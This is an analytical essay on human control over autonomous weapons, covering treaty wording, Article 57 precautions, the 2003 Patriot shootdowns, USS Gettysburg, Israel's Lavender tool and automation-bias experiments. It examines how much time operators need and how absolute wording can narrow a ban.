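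Article 36 admitted in 2016 that the tests of "sufficiency" were unsettled. It gave the example of a commander who sends a weapon against a group of fighting vehicles. If the vehicles are close together in an area the commander knows, a single legal assessment seems reasonable. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about the ground between them, and the law does not specify when a single assessment stops being reasonable. Article 36 also doubted that a better adjective would help, because "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are all vague until states define the elements of control.

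Pakistan saw a related danger in the GGE's draft, which allowed direct or indirect control "provided" that people determine that the attack will comply with the law. Pakistan argued that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making that determination in good faith beforehand, regardless of its capacity to constrain the weapon afterwards. A standard of "sufficient time" would have the same problem if a state could meet it by sincerely believing that the time was sufficient.

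Docherty responds to the general charge of vagueness by arguing that the law often uses standards like this. For example, a commander can be criminally liable for the acts of subordinates under the commander's "effective command and control", although no treaty defines that phrase numerically. Courts, commentaries and government practice clarify such terms over time. Roff and Moyes also rely on review after the event. In their account, accountability identifies the people responsible and influences how they behave beforehand, because they know they may face consequences.

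Review would work less well here than the comparison suggests. An investigator would need to know when the alert appeared, what the screen showed and when the attack became irreversible, and the military under investigation would hold those records. The blame may also fall on an operator who had four seconds and froze. Roff and Moyes partly address this by also holding the organizations that produce the system accountable. Even so, review comes after people have died, and it needs a body with the authority to conduct it.

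Minimum conditions are a better answer. ICRAC's wording specifies what the deliberation must cover. The red box would not meet that requirement, because an operator who sees only a box cannot consider what else the explosion might hit. In 2019 the research panel iPRAW urged the GGE to focus on describing minimum requirements for human control. Reaching Critical Will reported that by 2025 Article 36 thought control needed specific rules to give it substance, and that the rolling text was supplying them.

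A treaty could go further and require each military to time ordinary operators, under a realistic workload, as they make the judgements on ICRAC's list. Governments would still run their own tests, but other states could ask for the results. "Sufficient time" is easier to check in this way than proportionality, which commanders also judge for themselves. Militaries can test in a simulator whether typical operators finish a task in 10 seconds, but nobody can measure in advance whether a future attack will be proportionate. So the objection is a good reason to reject the bare phrase, but a much weaker reason to reject a version that specifies the task and the operator.

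### Weapons that react in seconds

Crews of some weapons, such as guns that defend ships against missiles, hardly ever have time to deliberate on each target. If lawful control requires "sufficient time for deliberation" on every target, navies have been violating that requirement for decades, and few governments would sign a treaty that imposed it.

In its first statement, ICRAC put such weapons in a separate category, called "Sense and React to Military Objects", and gave Mantis, Phalanx and C-RAM as examples, all of which shoot at incoming munitions. It did not regard them as fully autonomous, since they repeat a small set of programmed actions in uncluttered surroundings, from a fixed base or a ship, with a very low risk to civilians. People also watch them constantly and can shut them down quickly. ICRAC thought they "may be acceptable" for defence against military objects but urged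 caution about expanding their role. Two days later, *Closing statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014) called on states to consider a ban on autonomous weapons, possibly with allowances for "certain purely defensive, automated systems".

Docherty reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. The campaign's proposed treaty covers every weapon that uses sensors to select and engage targets, including Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Docherty thought the final treaty was unlikely to restrict these systems, because they operate within tight limits, fire at munitions and let a person override them. In her view, they already seem to be under meaningful human control.

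ICRAC treats time to deliberate as necessary, so it must make an exception for weapons that do not allow it. Docherty treats it as one component among several, so a narrow range of targets and a controlled environment can make up for its absence. Her approach needs no exception, but a government could use the same reasoning to defend a weapon that campaigners oppose, by arguing that it has good sensors and operates in a small area. An explicit exception is harder to extend to other weapons if its drafters word it narrowly.

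Any exception would need to define carefully what the weapon is allowed to shoot at. An exception for "defensive" weapons would be very broad, because an army can describe almost any weapon as defending its troops. "Military objects" is narrower, but it includes tanks and aircraft with people inside. An exception for incoming munitions is closest to the examples from ICRAC and Docherty, but it still depends on the weapon recognizing munitions correctly. During the Iraq war, American Patriot missiles, a defensive system, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, which ICRAC cites as an example of the errors that a rushed veto causes.

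The crew of a defensive gun can also make some of its judgements before switching to automatic mode. It may have many minutes to check whether airliners or friendly aircraft are nearby. The crew then judges an area of sky over a certain period rather than each object that enters it. This meets a requirement for sufficient time only if drafters let one judgement cover many targets, which Article 36 would permit within a single bounded attack. That judgement remains valid only while the conditions the crew checked stay the same. If an airliner changes course towards the ship, the crew has to notice and switch the gun off before the gun treats the airliner as a threat.

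## Evidence on how much time operators need

The best-documented cases of crews failing to overrule an automated weapon in time are the two Patriot shootdowns of allied jets in Iraq in 2003, which ICRAC cited as a warning about rushed vetoes. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and several missile launchers. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system over more than 35 years, studied the shootdowns for the Army. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that the battery cannot fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

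### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent the object a coded Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and the crew fired when no reply came.

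The inquiry into the shootdown found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The figures differ by at least a factor of six, even though the shootdown has been studied very closely. Neither figure has a stated starting point. Both could be right if, for instance, the minute began when the aircraft first appeared on the radar and the 10 seconds began when the computer labelled it a missile, but this is only a guess.

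The RAF board did not treat a shortage of time as the main problem. It listed eight contributory factors, most of which concerned bad information:

- The computer's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered models from all over the world and not just the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about.
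- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

The board also criticized the rules of engagement, the planning of aircraft routes and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

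The remaining factor was firing doctrine and training. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A delay could therefore have saved the aircraft even if nobody had used the time to think. But the crew believed that a missile was heading for them, and if they had been right, waiting might have killed them. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

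### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After losing the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody had taken what Hawley calls a "second look".

Eleven days later, the radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. To prepare for an attack, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

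Central Command described the start of the incident differently. According to a December 2004 press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a first battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and alerted headquarters, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery made it too. In both accounts, the people involved had several screens that agreed with one another. That agreement would have reassured them, but it was weak evidence if the same kind of radar and software produced each picture.

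An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director on the grounds that there had been enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The crew still had time to abort the missile after the launch, but they thought they had fired at a real ballistic missile and had no reason to stop it.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another friendly shootdown less likely, but Hawley says it effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

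### Why operators with a veto seldom use it well

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, thought the Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq. In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Patriot also destroyed two friendly aircraft. That was only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but because there were so few real missiles, 2 of the Patriot's 11 engagements were mistakes. An operator who believes every alert will do well under heavy attack but badly when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

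Hawley is less confident that people can supervise these systems effectively. He reports that the general who asked for the Army study described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it very hard to stay alert while nothing happens. Operators who have been watching instead of controlling are slower to notice when something goes wrong, and then need time to understand the situation before they can act sensibly. Automation can therefore increase the time operators need, as well as reducing the time available.

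The Patriot's design and the crews' training made this worse. The system's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, and an Army board criticized the training for "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army later changed the software, the chain of command and some of the training, but crews still had similar accidents in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

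*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence by Bode and Watts, covers the Patriot system and the shooting down of three airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, summarizes Bode and Watts's concern that a "human in the loop" may become a rubber stamp, pressing a button with little insight into what the system is doing or why.

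AI agents, which pursue goals through many steps and may delegate work to other agents, may make it harder for operators to intervene in time. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and asked whether they suit such agents. They argue that the agents erode the operator's understanding of the system, shorten the window for intervening and increase the supervisory load. They did not assess how well people can supervise the agents, because the practices they reviewed did not include the necessary experiments on human operators.

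Air defences still hit friendly aircraft even when people decide whether to fire. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles. Its captain decided to fire, and the ship shot down one jet, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other.

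Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that a voice on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, although the ship had launched both missiles within about a minute. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's data link and IFF had been failing, that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down, and that calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a crew that did not speak up forcefully enough.

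The Gettysburg's problems resembled the Patriot's, although the ship's crew had much more control over the decision to fire. Requiring a person to approve each attack does not help much if that person is mistaken about what is in the air.

### Experiments on time pressure and trust in machines

Accident reports cannot show how often rushed crews make the right decision, because investigators write them when something has gone wrong. Experiments can measure this, but few have used soldiers.

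Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran an experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of about the same age, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Each participant looked at pictures of ten aircraft and judged whether they were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. The time limit was 10 or 7 seconds, and the experimenters hid part of each picture. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

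Cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than civilians, according to both sets of figures in the paper. Its summary tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. For civilians the two rates were almost the same.

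Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including education about AI, helps people trust machines to the right degree, though they say they cannot prove it. Part of the explanation may be that the civilians were close to guessing, so they had little reason to stick to their answers. In untimed practice rounds they got 52% of the aircraft right, about what guessing would produce with two options, while the cadets got 77%. The experiment cannot show how many seconds are enough, because the experimenters made rounds harder by both hiding more of the aircraft and shortening the time.

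Kahn and colleagues also describe the opposite of automation bias, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's correct advice. When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise. Operators can make this particular mistake only if they can redirect a weapon as well as stop it.

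A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. The supervisor of a more reliable weapon may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes overall.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples, in which participants made evaluations with and without AI advice. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make it more severe, because hurried participants gave the AI's answer more weight even when it was wrong. The AI's advice may also have partly offset the harm that hurrying did to their work. The researchers note that their simulation of time pressure may explain why the bias was no more frequent. Results from pathology also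 may not apply to operators facing incoming missiles.

A small experiment on robots is closer to the job of supervising a weapon. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four unfamiliar tunnels by itself. Participants could intervene by giving the robot points to head for when they thought it was in difficulty. Novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided to. The result is only suggestive with so few participants, but it is another reason to ask which kind of operator a time requirement is written for.

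### The report of 20 seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, described Lavender, an AI tool the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University project, quotes one of them as spending "20 seconds for each target" at that stage. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said that Lavender's list reached 37,000 people at one point, and that they spent only seconds on most of them, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify these anonymous accounts.

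The Israeli army disputed this account. In a reply to The Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. In a separate statement, the army said that operational commanders approve strikes and that its procedures require an individual assessment of each one. Kahn and colleagues, citing later journalism, also consider the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect".

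The two sides may partly be describing different steps, since an analyst could spend 20 seconds on a name and a commander could then assess the strike more carefully. It is unclear from the public accounts whether commanders did this or relied on the analyst's check.

Lavender was a tool that advised people, not an autonomous weapon, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it. The analysts' 20 seconds also differs from the Patriot crew's minute because no missile was approaching the analysts. By their own account, they hurried because the list was long and they thought most of the people on it were unimportant. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At five minutes each, it takes about 3,080 hours, which ten analysts could finish in 39 eight-hour days. If the officers' account is right, the army could have given them more time by assigning more analysts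 or accepting fewer targets. A rule that weapons must leave operators "sufficient time" would not have required the army to do either.

### Whether any general minimum can be defended

The figures above look comparable, but they measure different things:

| Case | Reported time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute, or under 10 seconds | Time the crew had to decide whether to fire |
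| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Almost 5 minutes | Delay before an order to cease fire |
| Cadets and civilians | 7 or 10 seconds | Limit that experimenters set |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds | Time one officer reported spending on a target |

None of these figures is the time a competent operator needs, and a treaty could not use any of them as a general minimum. If a treaty had required 60 seconds between the first alert and the decision to fire, the battery that destroyed the Tornado would have roughly complied, by the RAF's figure, but Patriots could not have intercepted ballistic missiles that allowed only a few seconds. A minimum of 5 seconds would permit those interceptions but would barely help an operator deciding whether a vehicle in a town is a target.

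Timed tests of ordinary crews, as proposed above, could support a minimum time for one weapon and one task. The tests would have to include faults and surprises, because a crew that faces only expected threats in a simulator will look faster than it would be in war. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

What the operator already knows appears to have the most effect on how much time they need, although these studies do not directly compare the factors involved. The RAF board concluded that a single encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado. Even a minute was not enough without that reply, which would have left the operators nothing to decide. The Gettysburg's crew lacked the same kind of information.

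Training comes next. Both the Patriot inquiries and the cadets' results support it, although the cadets' results cannot separate the effect of military training from that of skill at the task. The case for the interface depends more on one example, the order to make launchers ready. A screen that clearly showed that this order would fire a missile might have saved the F/A-18 without giving anyone more time.

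The number of simultaneous targets could have the largest effect, as in the example of the ship's gun facing three missiles. The evidence for this is thinner because none of these experiments measured how much each additional target slows people down. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm human operators and that defending against one requires a high level of automation. He would allow that automation only with expert crews who have learned from experience when to trust the system and when to check it.

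## Control "at all times" and the duty to cancel an attack

A rule that people must keep control "at all times" avoids the problem of deciding how many seconds an operator needs. Politicians and diplomats have used this kind of wording for years, usually without explaining what has to be constant. Some argue that existing law already requires such control, because attackers must cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

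### Texts that use absolute wording

In January 2021 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Members wanted people to have meaningful control over civil and military AI. This means that "at all times a human has the means" to correct the AI, stop it or switch it off, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Artificial intelligence*. Members were concerned about unforeseen behaviour, accidental intervention, cyber-attacks and interference by outsiders.

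In all of these cases, something has gone wrong with the AI, whereas a munition may be working as designed when a bus pulls up beside its target. Gilles Lebreton, the French member who wrote the committee report behind the resolution, had used broader wording in December 2020. Janes, a defence publisher, quotes Lebreton as writing that people must have the opportunity "to correct or halt them at any time", and to disable them if they behave unexpectedly. Lebreton put no condition on halting, so this wording covers the bus. The difference may be small in practice, since a switch that works when the software malfunctions will usually also work when a bus appears.

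The European Parliament went further on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *European Parliament adopts report on civil and military uses of AI* reports that members considered them lawful only under strict human control, with a human able to take over command at any time. A crew that can only destroy its munition in flight cannot take over command.

Austria's 2026 statement was shorter: "Humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems." Its delegate was arguing for treaty negotiations at the September meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the same meeting that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves. Austria did not explain what control would involve, so a government could agree with both statements.

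China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) also uses absolute wording. It describes acceptable autonomous weapons as "always under human control" and states that people can suspend them "at any time".

### Exercise, ability and responsibility

Control "at all times" can mean three things. Under *constant exercise*, a crew must never look away from its weapon. Under *constant ability*, the crew may look away if somebody could stop the weapon at any moment. Under *constant responsibility*, a commander answers for whatever the weapon does, even if nobody can stop it.

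| Text | Wording | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2021 | A human has "the means" to halt AI at all times | Ability |
| European Parliament, 2021 | People "must always have ultimate responsibility" | Responsibility |
| China, 2022 | People can suspend the weapon "at any time" | Ability |
| GGE draft, December 2025 | States and individuals remain responsible "at all times" | Responsibility |
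| Austria, 2026 | Humans "must always remain in control" | Unclear |

None of these texts clearly requires people to exercise control constantly. Türkiye rejected that reading when it opposed constant direct control in Geneva. Austria's sentence could mean that people must exercise control constantly, but it could equally mean that they must be able to step in.

Constant responsibility is the easiest reading to accept because it doesn't require the weapon to have any particular capability. The prospect of blame might make the commander more careful before launch, but it would not protect passengers on a bus that arrived after launch. Constant ability is the reading that would change how engineers build weapons, and the one that the argument from existing law tries to establish.

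### The argument from Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the precautions that attackers must take. It begins with a general duty of "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. A later paragraph requires attackers to call off or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they are aiming at something civilian or specially protected, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The argument runs as follows:

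1. Attackers must take constant care, and must cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.
2. These duties last until the weapon takes effect.
3. They bind people, not machines.
4. So a person must be able to stop the weapon throughout the attack.

In *Targeting people*, a policy note for Article 36, Brehm (2019) infers from this duty that an attacker "must be in a position to" assess the expected civilian harm and suspend or cancel the attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC defends at length most of the premises for an absolute requirement, but asks only that a person be able to intervene as far as this is feasible. In August 2026 the ICRC urged delegations to keep the GGE's detailed measures on human control, and again did not ask for control "at all times".

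That caution is reasonable, because the conclusion does not follow automatically. A driver has a duty to brake when a child runs into the road, and broken brakes are no excuse, because the duty to brake includes a duty to keep the brakes working. But someone who has thrown a stone has no duty to stop it in the air. Anyone arguing from Article 57 has to show that launching an autonomous weapon is more like driving than like throwing a stone.

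#### How long the duty lasts

The duty to cancel an attack covers more of a weapon's flight the earlier the attack begins. Suppose a munition searches for 40 minutes, selects a vehicle, and starts its final dive 4 seconds later. If the attack begins when the munition selects the vehicle, the crew's duty covers only the last few seconds of the flight, whereas if it begins at activation, the duty also covers the entire search.

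The ICRC holds that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that opinions differ. It gives two reasons. The first is by analogy with mines, since a CCW protocol applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. The second is that people must make the legal assessments, and they can do so only before activation because the weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention afterward.

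This second reason is too strong. If people could assess an attack only before activation, there would be little point in a duty to cancel it later. A weapon may allow intervention even if it doesn't need it. For example, a crew with a video feed and a stop command can reassess the attack at any point before the dive. The ICRC accepts this elsewhere in the same paper, where it says that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own and cites the continuing duty to cancel as evidence.

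The premise holds even if the ICRC is wrong about when an attack begins, because the duty of constant care covers more than attacks. According to *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, the duty applies constantly in the planning and execution of any military operation. A search for targets is part of an operation, whether or not it is already an attack.

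#### What it means for the duty to bind people

The ICRC explains that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can apply the law only through what people decide and do. On this view, it is always a person who decides to launch an attack, even if a machine picks the target.

But a person can sometimes fulfil a duty by using a machine. Suppose a commander chooses a munition whose software breaks off the dive when its camera detects a bus. The commander has taken a precaution, and the attack may end sooner than any operator could have ended it. Article 57 doesn't specify who must cancel an attack. The phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" introduces a different group of precautions.

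The ICRC replies that technical features of this kind do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. This seems right where the software is likely to miss something a person would catch, such as a crew trying to surrender. The reply is weaker for dangers that software recognizes more reliably than a tired operator. The premise therefore shows only that people must ensure that someone or something can stop the attack. Showing that a person must be able to stop it requires a further argument about what machines fail to detect.

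### Does "becomes apparent" imply a duty to watch?

Read literally, the duty to cancel applies only once somebody learns that the attack has become unlawful. A crew that launches its munition and switches off the screen would never learn this and would never have to cancel, so a negligent crew would have fewer duties than an attentive one.

The duty of constant care closes most of this loophole. In the ICRC's view, attackers must do everything feasible to learn an attack's likely consequences, and must keep that information up to date until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. A crew that ignores a working video feed would therefore be at fault. CCDCOE describes constant care as an obligation of conduct, and adds that greater risk to civilians generally calls for greater care. So a crew should watch a munition over a town more closely than one over open sea.

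Unlike a requirement of control "at all times", a duty like this varies with the circumstances. If hills block a munition's radio link for 20 minutes of a 40-minute flight, the crew has not necessarily broken the law. Lawyers would ask whether the crew could have flown the munition higher, sent up a second drone to relay the signal, or waited for the target to move into the open.

It also matters to whom the problem must be apparent. Suppose the munition's camera records the bus, but the software classifies it as irrelevant and never shows it to the crew. If only a person's knowledge counts, a military could reduce its duties by building weapons that send less information to their crews. The duty of constant care should rule this out too, but an investigator would have to show that passing on the image was feasible.

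Sometimes the danger is apparent to the crew, but they cannot act on it. Suppose a soldier on a ridge sees the bus arrive and radios the crew, who cannot stop the munition because it has no receiver. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 could have aborted the missile, but the danger had not become apparent to them.

### Shells and missiles that nobody can recall

The argument from Article 57 applies equally to artillery. Gunners also owe civilians constant care, yet they cannot stop a shell after firing it. If the argument were sound as it stands, every shell and unguided rocket would be unlawful. Nobody thinks this, so supporters of an absolute rule must explain what makes autonomous weapons different.

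This is partly because IHL has one test for weapons and another for attacks. As the ICRC explains, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A shell passes this test, which does not require that a weapon can be recalled. The duty to cancel is one of the rules on particular attacks, where it can affect the choice of weapon.

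Article 57 states the duty to cancel an attack without the word "feasible", but the ICRC describes it as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel. The ICRC uses the same wording for the rule in customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. When Algeria joined the Protocol in 1989, it declared that feasible precautions depend on the circumstances and "the information and means available at the time", according to the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

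"At the time" could mean the moment the bus appears, when the gunners cannot stop the shell and so breach no duty. It could also mean an hour earlier, when their commander may have been able to choose a guided munition with an abort command instead. The ICRC thinks the earlier moment counts. It argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. If an autonomous weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene, the attacker may have to use a slower weapon that a person can stop. An attacker choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to choose the one that allows rapid intervention.

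This is the best version of the argument from Article 57. Under it, attackers may not choose a weapon they cannot stop after launch if one they can stop would do the job. But they may use one they cannot stop if it is the only weapon that can reach the target and the attack is otherwise lawful. The argument therefore supports a strong preference for weapons that people can stop, but not a rule that people must be able to stop every weapon at all times.

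Shells and loitering munitions also differ in the time between the last human judgement and the impact. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each minute that civilians will arrive beside a target. If a shell takes 30 seconds to land, the chance that they arrive during its flight is about 0.25%. If a munition searches for 40 minutes and nobody can intervene, the chance is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. The ability to cancel the attack would therefore be roughly 70 times as likely to be needed in the second case.

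But flight time cannot be the whole explanation. A cruise missile travelling at 800 kilometres an hour takes 75 minutes to reach a target 1,000 kilometres away. On the same assumptions, the chance that civilians arrive during the flight is about 31%, higher than for the loitering munition. Yet a cruise missile is not unlawful merely because nobody can recall it.

The planners of a cruise missile strike know what the missile will hit, where and roughly when. They can study a bridge, for example, and choose an hour when few people cross it. The ICRC's main concern about autonomous weapons is that their users usually know none of these things. A commander who uses such a weapon must therefore assess in advance every strike it might carry out, over its whole area and period of operation.

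This difference is real, but it concerns what people know before launch, so a stop command is only one possible remedy. Commanders could also reduce the uncertainty by restricting targets. The ICRC recommends using autonomous weapons only against objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships, because their legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC contrasted these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon reaches it. It asked the GGE to restore the "by nature" restriction, which earlier drafts had contained.

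Restricting the targets helps more with distinction than with proportionality, because a tank remains a military target but refugees may walk past it. The ICRC would therefore also keep autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present. With all of these limits in place, a commander would have much less need to cancel an attack, and a gap in the radio link would matter less.

So Article 57 contains no rule of control "at all times", but a government could propose one as new law. The ICRC considers that existing IHL does not resolve every question about autonomous weapons. It also reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use, with the major exception of mines, have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. An absolute rule would mostly write current practice into law for a ship's defensive gun, but it would have much more effect on loitering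 munitions that fly beyond their operators' radio range.

### How absolute wording can narrow a ban

In a requirement, words like "always" and "entire" make a rule stricter. In the description of what a treaty bans, they have the opposite effect. Let C(t) mean that a person has control of the weapon at moment t:

- A treaty that requires control at all times demands C(t) for *every* t, so one gap breaks the rule.
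- A treaty that bans weapons without control during the entire process applies only if C(t) is false for *every* t, so one moment of control takes the weapon outside the ban.

China's working paper of 2022 uses the second kind of wording. It lists five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons:

1. They carry enough of a charge to be lethal.
2. Human intervention and control are absent "during the entire process of executing a task".
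3. Nobody can terminate the operation once it has started.
4. They kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. They learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

China suggested that states could ban weapons with all five characteristics, following the example of the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes an almost identical list from 2018, when China offered it as a definition of LAWS in general. The 2022 version was an advance in one respect, because it added a second category, acceptable weapons, which states would regulate.

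The ban itself would cover very few weapons. A munition that its crew can stop during only the first minute of its 40-minute flight would lack two of the five characteristics, because people have control at one point in the process and there is a way to terminate the operation. If the "process" includes the launch, pressing the launch button may also count as intervening, and then the ban would not cover any weapon that people launch.

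Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum emphasizes in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that the five criteria are cumulative, so the ban covers only weapons that meet all of them. A weapon that attacks everything in its path would escape the ban if its software never changed, because it would not "evolve". IHL already prohibits such a weapon, since nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. Any weapon that meets the fourth criterion is already illegal, so the ban would prohibit nothing new.

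China's paper proposes a ban only for weapons with all five characteristics, and leaves each country to decide on its own measures for acceptable ones. China could answer that its description of acceptable weapons is demanding, since people must be able to suspend them at any time. Its policy would be among the strictest in Geneva if every weapon that failed this test were unacceptable. But a munition with a 20-minute gap in its link fits neither the description of acceptable weapons nor the proposed ban. In Mako's interpretation, China would allow weapons in this middle group as long as people had "appropriate" involvement.

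Mako thinks the narrow definition protects weapons that China is developing. China's own explanation, which is compatible with Mako's, is that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence and their right to use the technology peacefully. China said that its list was not exhaustive and encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, but according to Mako, the threshold stayed the same through the GGE's 2025 sessions. China's *Working paper* (2025), from that November, refers to earlier Chinese position papers on military AI and contains no new definition.

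Løvold reported that the Review Conference left the content of any future instrument unclear, so the definition could still matter. Removing the cumulative test would not be enough to fix the definition. Even if states banned any lethal autonomous weapon that had just one of the other four characteristics, the munition with one minute of control would not meet the two that concern human control, because of the words "entire process" and "no way to terminate". Drafters would also have to specify *when* the absence of control makes a weapon unacceptable. If they chose "at any moment", they would ban the munition that loses its link for 20 minutes but cannot strike until the link returns. They could permit that munition and still ban the one that nobody can stop after its first minute by choosing "when a person would need to cancel the attack".

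## The 2026 dispute over control "throughout the operation"

In its last week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the GGE faced the same problem of *when* control matters. Delegations argued over the control clause, which is the paragraph on why human judgement and control are needed and how people may exercise them. Almost everyone accepted that nobody has to steer or supervise an autonomous weapon continuously. They disagreed about whether, after a commander has judged an attack lawful and launched the weapon, people must still be able to act on that judgement, or on a new one, while the weapon operates.

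### The July draft and the Chair's revision

The Chair's draft report of 7 July called for human judgement and control to uphold compliance with international law, particularly IHL. It added that this did not imply constant direct human control. Many governments already regarded this wording as a retreat. Sweden recalled that states had broadly supported "meaningful human control" for years and had then compromised on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning of 1 September. Germany said it had become clear over the summer that even the July wording did not work for everyone.

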